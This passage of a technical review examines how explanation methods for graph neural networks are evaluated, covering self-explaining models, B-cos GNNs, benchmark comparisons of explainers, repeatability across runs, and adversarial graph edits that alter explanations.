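Azzolin, Teso and colleagues also tested counterfactual fidelity, an older measure designed for self-explaining models. It comes from *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024), which found that the explanations these models give may not reflect how important each part is. The measure adds random noise to the selector's scores and checks whether the predictor's output changes, as it should if the scores matter. Depending on the model and dataset, it rejected between 5% and 95% of the uninformative explanations and between 7% and 93% of the complete ones, so it did not reliably separate the two.

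### Applying a model to its own explanation

A developer who loosens the size penalty to avoid such signals may let irrelevant edges into the explanation. Tai, Liu and colleagues found this effect with weak penalties in earlier work, which they recall in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026). Developers often end up with a weak penalty because they tune it for accuracy.

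In their newer work, Tai and colleagues study a different symptom, which they call self-inconsistency. If an explanation contains the evidence for a prediction, a selector that receives only this explanation should select all of it again, but in practice it often drops some edges or adds others. They measure self-inconsistency as the average difference between the edge scores from the two passes.

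The direct cause is message passing. In the four-node example from the first section, A had 3 after one round, and 2 of that came from C. If the explanation gives edge A–C a weight of one half, A gets only 2 in the second pass. The selector computes the score of edge A–B from the numbers at A and B, so this score can change even though the edge did not.

On BA-2Motifs, most of the changes affected edges outside the planted motif. To explain this, Tai and colleagues propose that a trained selector classifies some edges as important and others as unimportant using features that do not depend on the edges' surroundings, while the scores of the remaining edges are determined by their surroundings. As evidence, they show that the score of an edge outside the motif tended to change more when the scores around it changed more. When they strengthened the size penalty, the scores of motif edges also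 began to depend on their surroundings, and SMGNN's accuracy fell from above 95% to 81%.

The evidence fits the hypothesis but does not establish it. The correlation outside the motif is only moderate. Tai and colleagues take this as a sign that the selector identifies some edges there as unimportant, but any other source of variation would also weaken the correlation.

Self-consistency is also a poor proxy for faithfulness. In the RBGV example, if the model is applied to the violet node alone, there are no red or blue nodes, so the selector returns green. This is inconsistent with the original explanation and reveals the problem. But when the model is applied to the green node alone, the selector returns green again, so the explanation for a negative graph is consistent yet just as uninformative.

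Tai and colleagues use the inconsistency to correct the scores. Their method, Self-Denoising, lowers the first score $m$ of an edge in proportion to its change $\Delta s$ between the passes:

$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,\Delta s)\,m\big)$$

If a motif edge's score goes from 0.80 to 0.78 and an irrelevant edge's score goes from 0.85 to 0.45, the irrelevant edge ranks higher at first. With $\eta=1$, the corrected scores are 0.78 and 0.51, so the motif edge ranks higher. Across four models and four datasets, the correction improved the AUC against the expected answer in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4 to 6% to the computing time. Many of the gains were below one point, since most of the AUCs were already above 96%.

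These gains are in plausibility. The effect on Fid- was mixed, and for two of the four models it got worse on the Mutagenicity dataset. The correction also removes the reason to trust a self-explaining model, because the predictor used the original scores and the user sees the corrected ones. Tai and colleagues can retrain the predictor briefly on the corrected scores, which raised accuracy in every case, but the explanation then applies to a slightly different model.

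### Exact contributions in place of selection

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) takes another approach to built-in faithfulness. Its model uses the whole graph, without a selector, and is designed so that its output is exactly a sum of contributions, one for each feature of each node.

The building block is the B-cos transform, which researchers first used for images. An ordinary linear unit multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector. A B-cos unit uses a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1 and also takes into account how well the input's direction matches it, measured by the cosine $c$ of the angle between them:

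$$f(x)=\lVert x\rVert\,|c|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(c)=\big(|c|^{B-1}\hat w\big)\cdot x$$

When the exponent $B$ is set to 1, the unit is linear. At higher values, it responds strongly only to inputs that closely match its weights. The right-hand side has the form of a linear unit whose weights depend on the input. For example, with $B=2$, an input of (3, 4) and weights of (0, 1), the input's length is 5 and the cosine between the input and the weights is 0.8, so the output is $5\times0.8^2=3.2$. The effective weights are (0, 0.8), so the two features contribute 0 and 3.2.

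This form still holds when units are stacked in layers and when a node adds up its neighbours' messages. For any given graph, the whole network therefore reduces to a single list of effective weights. Multiplying each weight by its feature gives that feature's contribution, and the contributions always add up to the output. The network needs no bias terms or ReLU. Groß and colleagues analyse only networks that sum messages, so they used a GIN. They leave networks that average messages, or weight them by attention as a GAT does, to future work.

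Groß and colleagues conclude that their explanations are faithful by construction. The sum is exact, as they say, but an exact sum can still give no credit to a feature that the output depends on. In the example, changing the input from (3, 4) to (0, 4) raises the output from 3.2 to 4. The first feature therefore lowered the output by 0.8, yet its contribution was 0 because it acted only through the effective weights. Groß and colleagues also note that a ReLU network can be rewritten in a similar way, so exactness is not unique to B-cos networks. In their view, the advantage of B-cos networks is that the weights match the inputs, which should make the contributions meaningful.

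Their experiments test how well the contributions match an expected answer. For a motif of $k$ nodes, they take the $k$ highest-scoring nodes and compute the Jaccard index between these and the motif, which is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in either. The two post-hoc methods explain an ordinary GIN.

| Dataset | B-cos | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
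| BA-2Motifs | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Di-halo-benzene | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

For a five-node motif, four correct nodes give an index of 0.67 and five give 1, so an average of 0.84 means that roughly half the explanations were perfect and half missed one node. The B-cos explanations took about a millisecond each, compared with around 300 milliseconds for GNNExplainer.

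The di-halo-benzene result is the most informative of the three. Groß and colleagues built this dataset by attaching a benzene ring with two halogen atoms to existing molecules. The nine classes combine three halogens with three arrangements on the ring, so the B-cos model, which had perfect accuracy, must have used both the kind of atom and its position. But the expected answer includes all six carbons of the ring, and a model could distinguish the arrangements using only the two to four carbons that connect the halogens. Part of the 0.96 score may therefore come from nodes that a model doesn't need.

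Groß and colleagues say that these scores measure plausibility. They did not test faithfulness separately, and they leave a test that avoids unfamiliar graphs to future work. The comparison also involves different trained models, so the B-cos network may score higher because it learned the motifs more fully rather than because it explains itself better. Groß and colleagues could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy with their setup, which makes its low scores less conclusive.

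The design somewhat reduces accuracy on real molecules. The F1 score for classification fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1 and from 0.79 to 0.73 on a dataset of HIV inhibitors. On the digits, the B-cos model did better than the ordinary GIN. The contributions cover only nodes and their features, so they can't show a chemist which bond mattered.

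## Comparisons of explainers on real graphs

A bank that has trained a GNN on its customers' data has no known correct explanations to check an explainer against, so it has to rely on researchers' comparisons on real graphs. Gradient methods scored very differently in three such comparisons from 2022 to 2026.

### Seven explainers and two random baselines

Agarwal and colleagues, who derived the error bounds described earlier, also compared seven explainers on nine datasets. Five of the datasets are networks of scientific publications, including Cora and the much larger Ogbn-arxiv, and a sixth, MUTAG, contains molecules. The other three describe people: the German credit graph, the Recidivism graph of defendants released on bail, and the Credit defaulter graph. The last of these has 30,000 people, with edges between those who have similar payment behaviour and demographics, and the model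 predicts who will pay a credit card bill on time.

Each method, including the two random baselines, kept 25% of the features or edges at the target node. The table shows unfaithfulness (lower is better) on three of the datasets. The first four methods mask features and the next four mask edges. GNNExplainer can select features too, but its scores follow those of random edges. PGM-Explainer returns a network of related nodes, so neither baseline matches it exactly.

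| Method | Credit defaulter | Recidivism | Ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.098 | 0.312 | 0.529 |
| VanillaGrad | 0.092 | 0.233 | 0.528 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.147 | 0.308 | 0.528 |
| GraphLIME | 0.038 | 0.191 | 0.260 |
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.338 |
| GraphMask | 0.012 | 0.053 | 0.586 |
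| PGM-Explainer | 0.283 | 0.128 | 0.413 |

On the Credit defaulter graph, GNNExplainer did no better than random edges, GraphMask did clearly better, and PGM-Explainer's error was 14 times as large.

The paper states that random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most datasets, but its tables show this for only two of the nine, Recidivism and MUTAG. On MUTAG, the standard error (0.029) is larger than the score (0.022). GraphLIME had the lowest score on all five publication networks, and GraphMask on the two credit graphs. Random edges do have the lowest average over all nine datasets. Over the eight node-classification datasets, however, random edges and GNNExplainer both average 0.069, and more than three quarters of that comes from Ogbn-arxiv.

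The tables do support a narrower criticism of GNNExplainer, which scored within 0.003 of random edges on all eight of these datasets.

Ranking all nine methods on one scale is also misleading, because methods that mask edges have a large advantage over those that mask features. On the Credit defaulter graph, random features have an unfaithfulness of 0.098 and random edges only 0.020. VanillaGrad's feature mask scores 0.092, slightly better than chance, while GNNExplainer's edge mask scores 0.021, which is much lower but no better than chance.

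### Whether the explainers are at fault

Part of the problem lies with the models. Deleting a random three quarters of a person's edges in the Credit defaulter graph changed the predicted probabilities by only 0.02, on a scale that goes up to 1.41, and the same deletion on Cora changed them by 0.004. This leaves an explainer little room to do better than random deletion. The masks also leave the features of the remaining neighbours intact, which further limits the change.

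The score can also be better for random edges than for a good explanation. The Credit defaulter graph has about 48 edges per person, and GraphSAGE, the architecture used in this experiment, usually averages over neighbours. Suppose 12 of a customer's 48 neighbours pay late. The average for late payment is then 0.25, and it will be roughly the same in a random quarter of the neighbours. An explainer that picks out the 12 late payers has found what makes the customer look risky, but the average over its selection is 1, so its unfaithfulness is higher than that of random edges. If the model summed over neighbours instead, keeping only the late payers would preserve the total of 12, while keeping a random quarter would reduce it to about 3.

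Neither point accounts for GNNExplainer's poor results, because its instability scores suggest that it chose edges almost at random. Two independent random selections of a quarter of the edges differ, on average, on $2\times0.25\times0.75=0.375$ of them. For slightly altered copies of a node in the three graphs of people, the instability was 0.375 or 0.376 for random edges and between 0.374 and 0.377 for GNNExplainer, so its explanations of the node and the copy overlapped about as much as two random selections would. Flipping a single sensitive feature changed its explanations almost as much (0.359 to 0.366).

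Dozens of similar neighbours may cause this, since many different sets of edges then preserve the prediction equally well. In the flag model, which has two such neighbours, GNNExplainer's starting values determine which edge it keeps. The results are therefore evidence against GNNExplainer on these graphs. They are weaker evidence about the other explainers, although the score can detect large differences, such as GraphMask's lead on the credit graphs and GraphLIME's on Ogbn-arxiv.

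### A fairness score that rewards unchanging explanations

GraphMask had by far the best counterfactual fairness scores, between 0.004 and 0.013. An explainer scores well on this measure if its explanation stays the same when the sensitive feature changes, even when the model discriminates.

It also penalises an explainer that reveals the discrimination. Suppose a model approves a man's loan application and refuses an identical one from a woman. The explainer reports his income as the reason for approval and her gender as the reason for refusal. It scores worse because its explanation changed along with the decision.

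This also helps explain why counterfactual fairness mismatch and instability have a correlation of 0.85. Both measure the distance between the explanation for a node and the explanation for an altered copy of it, and they differ only in how the copy is altered. An explainer whose output never changes scores zero on both, and one that selects at random scores about 0.375.

The correlation comes from 27 pairs of scores, one for each of nine methods on three datasets. Twelve of the pairs belong to GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and the two random baselines, which all score close to chance. Without these four methods, the correlation falls to about 0.35 across only 15 pairs, which is weak evidence that stable explanations are fairer.

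### GraphFramEx

Also in 2022, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, criticised the field's reliance on a few synthetic datasets and proposed a common procedure for evaluating explainers on node classification. It combines the two fidelity scores into a characterization score, which is a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{Char}=\frac{w_++w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}_+}+\dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{Fid}_-}}$$

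The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the formula that Tan and colleagues applied to their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The molecule in the section on deletion tests had a Fid+ of 0.60 and a Fid- of 0.05, which gives a characterization score of 0.74.

The ranking of explainers can depend on the weights. Suppose one explainer has a Fid+ of 0.9 and a Fid- of 0.5, and another has a Fid+ of 0.5 and a Fid- of 0.1. Both score 0.64 with equal weights. If necessity gets a weight of 0.8, the first scores 0.78 and the second 0.55. The score is zero for any explanation with a Fid+ of zero, such as the single edge A–B in the flag model, even though that edge is sufficient.

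The main result of *GraphFramEx* is that personalised PageRank performed best on the synthetic benchmarks, while gradient-based methods did better on tasks with a complex graph structure. No method was best on every dimension. PageRank does not use the trained model, so its success supports the warning by Faber and colleagues about trivial explanations. It also means that doing well on those benchmarks is a poor reason to use an explainer on real data. *GraphFramEx* then applies its procedure to fraud in eBay's transaction graphs, a setting where a company might use an explainer.

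Other researchers have since used the characterization score in different fields. *SMUG-Explain* (2024) uses it to choose among explanations of musical scores, and acknowledges that it assumes the characterization score is suitable. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) uses it on graphs of computer programs. The characterization score has the same problems as the fidelity scores it combines, including their dependence on graphs unfamiliar to the model.

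### Pertinence

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of the three comparisons and covers the broadest range of tasks. It tested eight explainers of several kinds, whereas GNNX-Bench concentrated on perturbation-based ones. The tests covered classification and regression for both nodes and edges, using two-layer GCNs and GATs. Each of the five datasets had one node task and one edge task. Two of the datasets, BA-Shapes and a random graph with invented labels, are synthetic.

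Their measure of faithfulness, Pertinence, is the share of steps at which deleting edges in the explainer's order lowers the output more than deleting them in a random order:

$$\text{Pertinence}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb 1\{C(k)<C_j(k)\}$$

$C(k)$ is the model's output after the $k$ highest-ranked edges are deleted, and $C_j(k)$ is its output after $k$ deletions in the $j$-th random order. $K$ is the number of deletions in the explainer's order needed to change the prediction, up to a maximum of 100. For features, the evaluator replaces values with those of a typical node from another class instead of deleting them. According to Nerini and colleagues, a random explanation scores 0.5.

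This design includes the random baseline in the score; with most earlier measures, the evaluator had to add it. The table shows the results for classification. LRP passes the prediction score back through the network layer by layer. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution are gradient methods that suppress negative signals.

| Explainer | Node tasks: features | Node tasks: edges | Edge tasks: features | Edge tasks: edges |
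|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients lead in every column. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default because it took at most 0.03 seconds per explanation, while Integrated Gradients took up to 1.3 seconds on some tasks.

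On edges, Input×Gradient and GNNExplainer differ less in practice than in their Pertinence scores. In node classification, changing the prediction (or reaching the limit) took an average of 38 deletions in Input×Gradient's order and 43 in GNNExplainer's, with standard deviations of about 23 for both.

Nerini and colleagues generated about two million explanations, but this figure overstates the independent evidence. They explained 100 predictions for each of the ten tasks, using two models and eight explainers, which makes 16,000 combinations. Most of the two million must therefore be repeated explanations of the same predictions, which they needed to measure repeatability.

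### Ties and the chance level

Pertinence counts a tie as a failure, so its true chance level is often below 0.5. Suppose an account has edges to four trading partners, and the model's output depends on only one of these edges. The best explanation ranks that edge first, so deleting one edge changes the prediction. It scores 0.75, because a quarter of the random orders start with the same edge and tie with it. A random explanation scores 0.27 on average. Counting each tie as half a win would raise the random explanation's average to 0.54, close to the intended 0.5.

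Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties can push scores below 0.5 and leave a correction to future work. In their practical guidelines, they nevertheless advise users to reject explanations with a Pertinence below 0.5 as worse than random. Because ties can lower scores, GraphMask's 0.31 on edge tasks does not prove that it is worse than chance, and GNNExplainer's 0.54 may be further above chance than it looks. Scoring a random explanation with the same procedure would show the actual chance level for each task.

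### Excluded explainers and closed code

To enter the comparison, an explainer had to handle classification and regression for both nodes and edges, score both features and edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. These rules excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GNN-LRP and GraphLIME, among others. Of the eight remaining methods, only GNNExplainer and GraphMask were designed for GNNs. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias. Their claim that a simple gradient method matches or outperforms more complex ones therefore does not extend to most explainers built for GNNs, including GraphLIME, which had the best unfaithfulness score on five of the nine datasets in the 2022 comparison.

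The researchers' library is proprietary, although readers can ask them for selected pieces of code. Others can rebuild the measures from the paper's pseudocode, but they cannot check how the researchers ran each explainer. Some details of the data are also unclear. For example, the paper describes BA-Shapes as 100 graphs of 70 nodes each, which would be 7,000 nodes, but its table lists 700.

GNNExplainer also scored low in an independent comparison, so an error in the closed code is a less likely reason for its low scores. *WOMBAT* (2026) compared explainers on molecules using white-box models, whose construction determines the correct explanations. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients had a mean average precision of 0.96, compared with 0.40 for GNNExplainer and 0.34 for the baseline.

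### Why GNNExplainer ranks edges poorly

Nerini and colleagues attribute the success of gradient methods to their direct access to the model's weights. They say GNNExplainer and GraphMask lack this access and must rely on random perturbations, which add noise.

GNNExplainer starts with a random mask, but its updates are not random, because its gradient descent uses derivatives that pass back through the model's weights to each edge.

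The benchmark's own results also contradict the proposed reason, a lack of access to the model. In node classification, GNNExplainer scored 0.90 on features and 0.54 on edges. It had the same access in both cases, so that can't explain why it did poorly only on edges.

He, Mishne and colleagues found that GNNExplainer tends to keep only the sign of each edge's gradient. This explains part of its weakness, because without the gradient's size it cannot put the most important supporting edge first. But it should still rank supporting edges above opposing ones, which would be enough to beat a random order comfortably.

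Another cause seems plausible, though nobody has tested it on this benchmark. The benchmark requires scores for both features and edges. If GNNExplainer fits both masks together, the feature mask may be able to preserve the prediction on its own, in which case the objective barely favors one edge over another.

The other possible cause is the size penalty. When a two-class model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the prediction loss is 0.01 times the derivative of the class score. If the class score's derivative with respect to an edge's weight is 0.3, the prediction loss pushes that weight up with a strength of 0.003. A size penalty of 0.005 per edge outweighs this, so the weight shrinks even though the edge supports the prediction. Running GNNExplainer without the feature mask, and then with a smaller penalty, would show whether either cause matters.

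GNNExplainer has a repeatability score of 0.96 for edges in node classification, but its ranking of the edges could still be nearly random. Nerini and colleagues compare the normalised weights from two runs, not the rankings. If the weights in each run have a standard deviation of only 6% of their mean, two unrelated rankings also score about 0.96.

### Why the 2022 and 2026 results differ

Agarwal and colleagues concluded in 2022 that gradient-based methods were poor on faithfulness, while Nerini and colleagues in 2026 put two of them, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, first. The studies directly conflict only on Integrated Gradients, because Agarwal and colleagues did not test Input×Gradient. Both found the plain gradient weak. It was close to random features on several datasets in the 2022 study, which calls it VanillaGrad, and scored 0.61 on features in the 2026 study, which calls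 it Saliency.

Gradients did poorly in the 2022 study partly because the study compared feature masks with edge masks. It used gradients only to score features, which put them at a disadvantage against every method that masked edges. Nerini and colleagues used gradients to score both features and edges, and compared each kind of score with its own random baseline. But Integrated Gradients also did little better than random features in 2022, and it did worse than them on the Credit defaulter graph.

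The two scores also test different properties. Unfaithfulness measures whether the selected features are sufficient to reproduce the prediction, while pertinence measures whether removing the top-ranked features quickly lowers the output, which is closer to a test of necessity.

The same explanation can do badly on one measure and well on the other, even for a small linear model. Suppose the model has eight features, which contribute 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0 to the class score. These add up to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline recovers the contributions exactly, and the top quarter of its ranking consists of the two features that contribute 2.

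Keeping only these two features raises the probability to 0.98, a change of 0.25. A random pair changes it by 0.28 on average, so the correct explanation scores barely better than chance on unfaithfulness. But removing either one lowers the class score to −1 and changes the prediction. If the evaluator removes features by setting them to zero, Pertinence is 0.75, the highest score possible here. The Integrated Gradients explanation is fully correct, but whether it looks reliable depends on which score the evaluator uses.

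How each study altered the features may add to the difference. Agarwal and colleagues set them to zero and tested each explanation on noisy copies of the node. Nerini and colleagues inserted values from a node with a different prediction, which pushes the output towards the other class. The architectures also differ, since the 2022 study mainly used GraphSAGE.

Calculating both scores for the same explanations and models would show how much each of these factors matters. The published results can't separate their effects. Cora is the only dataset that both studies used, and in the 2022 study, Integrated Gradients and random features both had an unfaithfulness of 0.002 on it.

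## Repeating the explanation and changing the graph slightly

Anyone with a model and an explainer can check whether the explanation stays the same when it should, even without a planted answer. Researchers do this in three ways, and a changed explanation means something different in each.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different explanation means |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random start | Model and graph | The model's reasons are the same, so the difference comes from the explainer |
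| The model, through retraining or another architecture | Graph | The explainer is erratic, or the two models rely on different things |
| A few edges or features | Model and prediction | The explainer is erratic, or the model now relies on other evidence |

The explainer's own randomness affects all three experiments. If an explainer replaces four of its ten edges each time it reruns, it will also replace about four after an irrelevant change to the graph. The results of the other two experiments are therefore hard to interpret without a rerun with nothing changed for comparison.

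### Running the explainer again

Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *GNNX-Bench*, ran five explainers on the same trained GCN, each with three random seeds. They kept 10 edges per explanation and measured the overlap between explanations with the Jaccard index. Two sets of 10 edges have an index of 0.82 if they share nine edges and 0.33 if they share five. *GNNX-Bench* also compared the GCN's explanations with those for a GAT, a GIN and a GraphSAGE model.

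The table gives averages over the three pairs of seeds and over the three other architectures. RCExplainer looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer: new seed | GNNExplainer: new architecture | PGExplainer: new seed | PGExplainer: new architecture | RCExplainer: new seed | RCExplainer: new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
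| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| IMDB-B | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| AIDS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

With a new seed, GNNExplainer was the least repeatable of the five explainers on every dataset except MUTAG, and RCExplainer was the most repeatable on every dataset except Mutagenicity. On IMDB-B, which contains networks of film actors, two runs of GNNExplainer shared only about three of their ten edges.

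Even randomly chosen explanations overlap, especially in small molecules. Two random choices of 10 edges from a molecule with 31 bonds, the average in Mutagenicity, have an index of about 0.20, so GNNExplainer's 0.47 there is well above chance. The average molecule in AIDS has only 16 bonds, which raises the chance level to about 0.46. The chance level is 0.72 for a molecule with 12 bonds and 1 for one with 10 or fewer. Much of GNNExplainer's 0.80 on AIDS may therefore be due to the small size of the molecules there.

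GNNExplainer's explanations contained different edges from run to run, but their sufficiency varied little. Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist for the same prediction, as with the edges A–B and A–C in the flag model. They also removed the explanations from the graphs and retrained GNNs on what remained, and these models often still predicted the right class. In such cases, low repeatability shows that a single explanation is incomplete.

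A user can show this by running the explainer 20 times and reporting how often each edge appears. In the flag model, A–B and A–C would each appear in about half the runs. The frequency measures how consistently the explainer chooses an edge, which makes it a kind of confidence score, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that edge.

### Repeatability no better than chance

Measurements of GNNExplainer's repeatability differ widely. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) explained molecules from the Mutagenicity dataset and reran GNNExplainer five times. On average, 0.12 of the five edges in each explanation changed, or 2.4%. The index of 0.47 in the table implies that roughly 36% of the edges changed on the same dataset. The studies kept different numbers of edges and may have explained different molecules, but this hardly accounts for a gap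 that large. A plausible cause is that the studies differed in whether the software drew new starting weights for the mask in every run.

PGExplainer's explanations did not change in these reruns, although its index in the table is well below 1. Kosan and colleagues compared separately trained copies of the explainer, whereas a single trained copy can return the same scores every time. A bank that trains PGExplainer once may therefore find it perfectly repeatable and not notice that a second copy would have selected other edges.

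A year after their first study, Li, Pang and colleagues reported much worse results for GNNExplainer in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025). They ran it five times on three synthetic datasets and two molecular datasets, Benzene and Fluoride-Carbonyl. The next table shows how many edges differed between two runs and how many of the selected edges were in the expected answer. The chance levels are calculated for a graph of average size, with each chemical bond counted once.

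| Dataset | Edges that differed | By chance | Correct edges | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG+House | 37% | 61% | 62% | 39% |
| SG+Diamond | 64% | 64% | 37% | 36% |
| SG+Wheel | 52% | 43% | 48% | 57% |
| Benzene | 73% | 73% | 28% | 27% |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 77% | 78% | 23% | 22% |

On three of the five datasets, GNNExplainer scored almost the same as random selection on both measures. It did worse than random on SG+Wheel and clearly better only on SG+House. Redundant evidence doesn't adequately account for these results, because an explainer that alternated between several good explanations of a motif should still select more correct edges than a random one.

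### Explaining another model

In the first table, changing the architecture lowered RCExplainer's index on Proteins from 0.88 to 0.40. Since RCExplainer is repeatable on this dataset, the change of model must account for most of the drop. GNNExplainer's index stayed at 0.28. On four of the six datasets, GNNExplainer's explanations for two different architectures were about as similar as two of its explanations for the same GCN, so comparing them shows almost nothing about whether the models differ.

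Kosan and colleagues treat it as desirable for explanations to agree across architectures. This makes sense if the goal is to learn about the data, for example which part of a molecule makes it toxic. For someone checking a model, agreement can be a fault, because equally accurate architectures may use different parts of the graph.

A deletion test can help separate the two cases. If the GCN's explanation is sufficient only for the GCN, and the GIN's only for the GIN, the explanations probably differ because the models do. If both explanations are equally sufficient for both models, the explainer may have selected different pieces of redundant evidence. Training a second GCN from another seed would also help show how much the explanation changes when the architecture stays the same.

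Cvetković and colleagues studied GNNExplainer on well-understood data. They trained GCN, GAT and GIN models to tell Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, from Barabási–Albert graphs, in which a few nodes have very many neighbours. They also used randomised versions of four real networks. The models classified every graph correctly, but GNNExplainer's feature importance values varied substantially with the architecture, training settings and random seed. These values often did not match what the theory of these graphs suggests, such as an emphasis on how many neighbours the nodes have.

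Here too, the models may have used different rules. Suppose each graph has 1,000 nodes with about four neighbours on average. A Barabási–Albert graph usually has nodes with dozens of neighbours, while an Erdős–Rényi graph almost never has one with 20. About 9% of the nodes in the Erdős–Rényi graph have at most one neighbour, but the Barabási–Albert graph has none of these if each new node brings two edges. A model can therefore classify every graph correctly by checking either for hubs or for poorly connected nodes.

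GNNExplainer's scores could therefore be faithful even if they vary across architectures and training settings or don't match theory. Variation across seeds is stronger evidence against GNNExplainer if the seed affects only the explainer. If the seed also affects the GNN's training, the model's rule may have changed. The results still support the researchers' warning against drawing general conclusions about GNNs from one set of GNNExplainer scores.

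### Adding a few random edges

Kosan and colleagues also added up to five random edges to each graph and compared the explanations before and after. The more edges they added, the less similar the explanations were. RCExplainer and PGExplainer were consistently the most stable, while GNNExplainer and CF², which fit each graph separately, were less stable. All methods did worse on the dense graphs in IMDB-B.

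GNNExplainer's poor stability here is hard to interpret because its repeated explanations on IMDB-B share only three of ten edges even without added noise. The similarity formula also compares only the two sets of edges and doesn't require the prediction to stay the same. The stability bounds of Agarwal and colleagues don't resolve this, since they limit how much some explainers' scores can change but don't establish whether a given change is right.

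### Edits chosen to change the explanation

Li and colleagues tested what happens when an adversary chooses the edits. The adversary knows the explainer's loss function and the edges in the original explanation. The edits must preserve those edges, the predicted class and the general distribution of neighbour counts. The table shows the share of explanation edges that the explainer replaced after two edits to a molecule and after ten edits to a network of Amazon products that customers buy together.

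| Explainer | Molecules: random edits | Molecules: chosen edits | Products: random edits | Products: chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 35% | 65% | 21% | 42% |
| PGExplainer | 45% | 65% | 8% | 36% |
| GSAT | 26% | 70% | 12% | 32% |

Two deliberately chosen edits replaced about three of the five edges in a molecule's explanation. The reruns described above changed at most 2.4% of the edges in these molecules' explanations, so randomness in the explainers is not the cause. Even two random edits replaced between a quarter and almost half of the edges, so a data-entry error could also have a large effect.

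The edited graphs also misled explainers that the adversary had not targeted. Li and colleagues tested CAM, GraphSVX (which uses a surrogate model), Gem and a gradient method. Across the six datasets, these four replaced between 25% and 55% of the edges in their explanations, and none was stable on every dataset.

On average, the model's confidence in its prediction changed by less than 0.01 on the molecules. Increases and decreases can cancel out in this average, so individual predictions may have changed more.

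It is also unclear how often the explanation should have changed. The original evidence stays in the graph, but an added edge can supply new evidence. If an edit gave a molecule a second toxic group, a faithful explainer could reasonably include both groups or switch to the new one. In the researchers' own example, a model correctly flags a malicious user in a social network because of links to other malicious users. An adversary adds links to innocent people, and the explainer then attributes the prediction to those links. This is an error only if the model still relies on the original links, and counting replaced edges doesn't establish whether it does.

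### Whether the explanations became less accurate

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* addresses this partly by using synthetic graphs with a planted answer. Zhong Li's 2025 thesis, *Trustworthy anomaly detection for smart manufacturing*, includes the study as a chapter and gives detailed results. (Jiate Li, who led the two studies discussed above, is a different researcher.) In the attack, GXAttack, the attacker has full knowledge of the GNN and of PGExplainer. Accuracy is the Jaccard index between the explanation and the planted answer.

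On seven datasets generated with ShapeGGen, GXAttack changed between three and seven edges on average. PGExplainer's accuracy fell on all of them, for example from 0.64 to 0.38 on Syn2, while at most 0.2% of the predicted labels changed. Fifteen random edits had almost no effect, but these edits are a weak comparison because they can fall anywhere in the graph. If they are spread evenly over the 521 nodes of Syn3, about four in five nodes will have no edit that touches them or a direct neighbour. When Li rewired edges near the target at random, explanations became even less accurate than under GXAttack, but between 16% and 27% of the predicted labels also changed.

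The next table shows how the edits affected other explainers in one run.

| Explainer | Syn2: before → after | Fall | Syn3: before → after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.65 → 0.35 | 46% | 0.49 → 0.30 | 37% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 → 0.40 | 44% | 0.54 → 0.34 | 37% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.71 → 0.40 | 44% | 0.51 → 0.30 | 41% |
| GNN-LRP | 0.71 → 0.39 | 45% | 0.51 → 0.30 | 41% |
| SubgraphX | 0.53 → 0.38 | 30% | 0.30 → 0.14 | 52% |
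| Random explanation | 0.17 → 0.10 | 44% | 0.14 → 0.10 | 24% |

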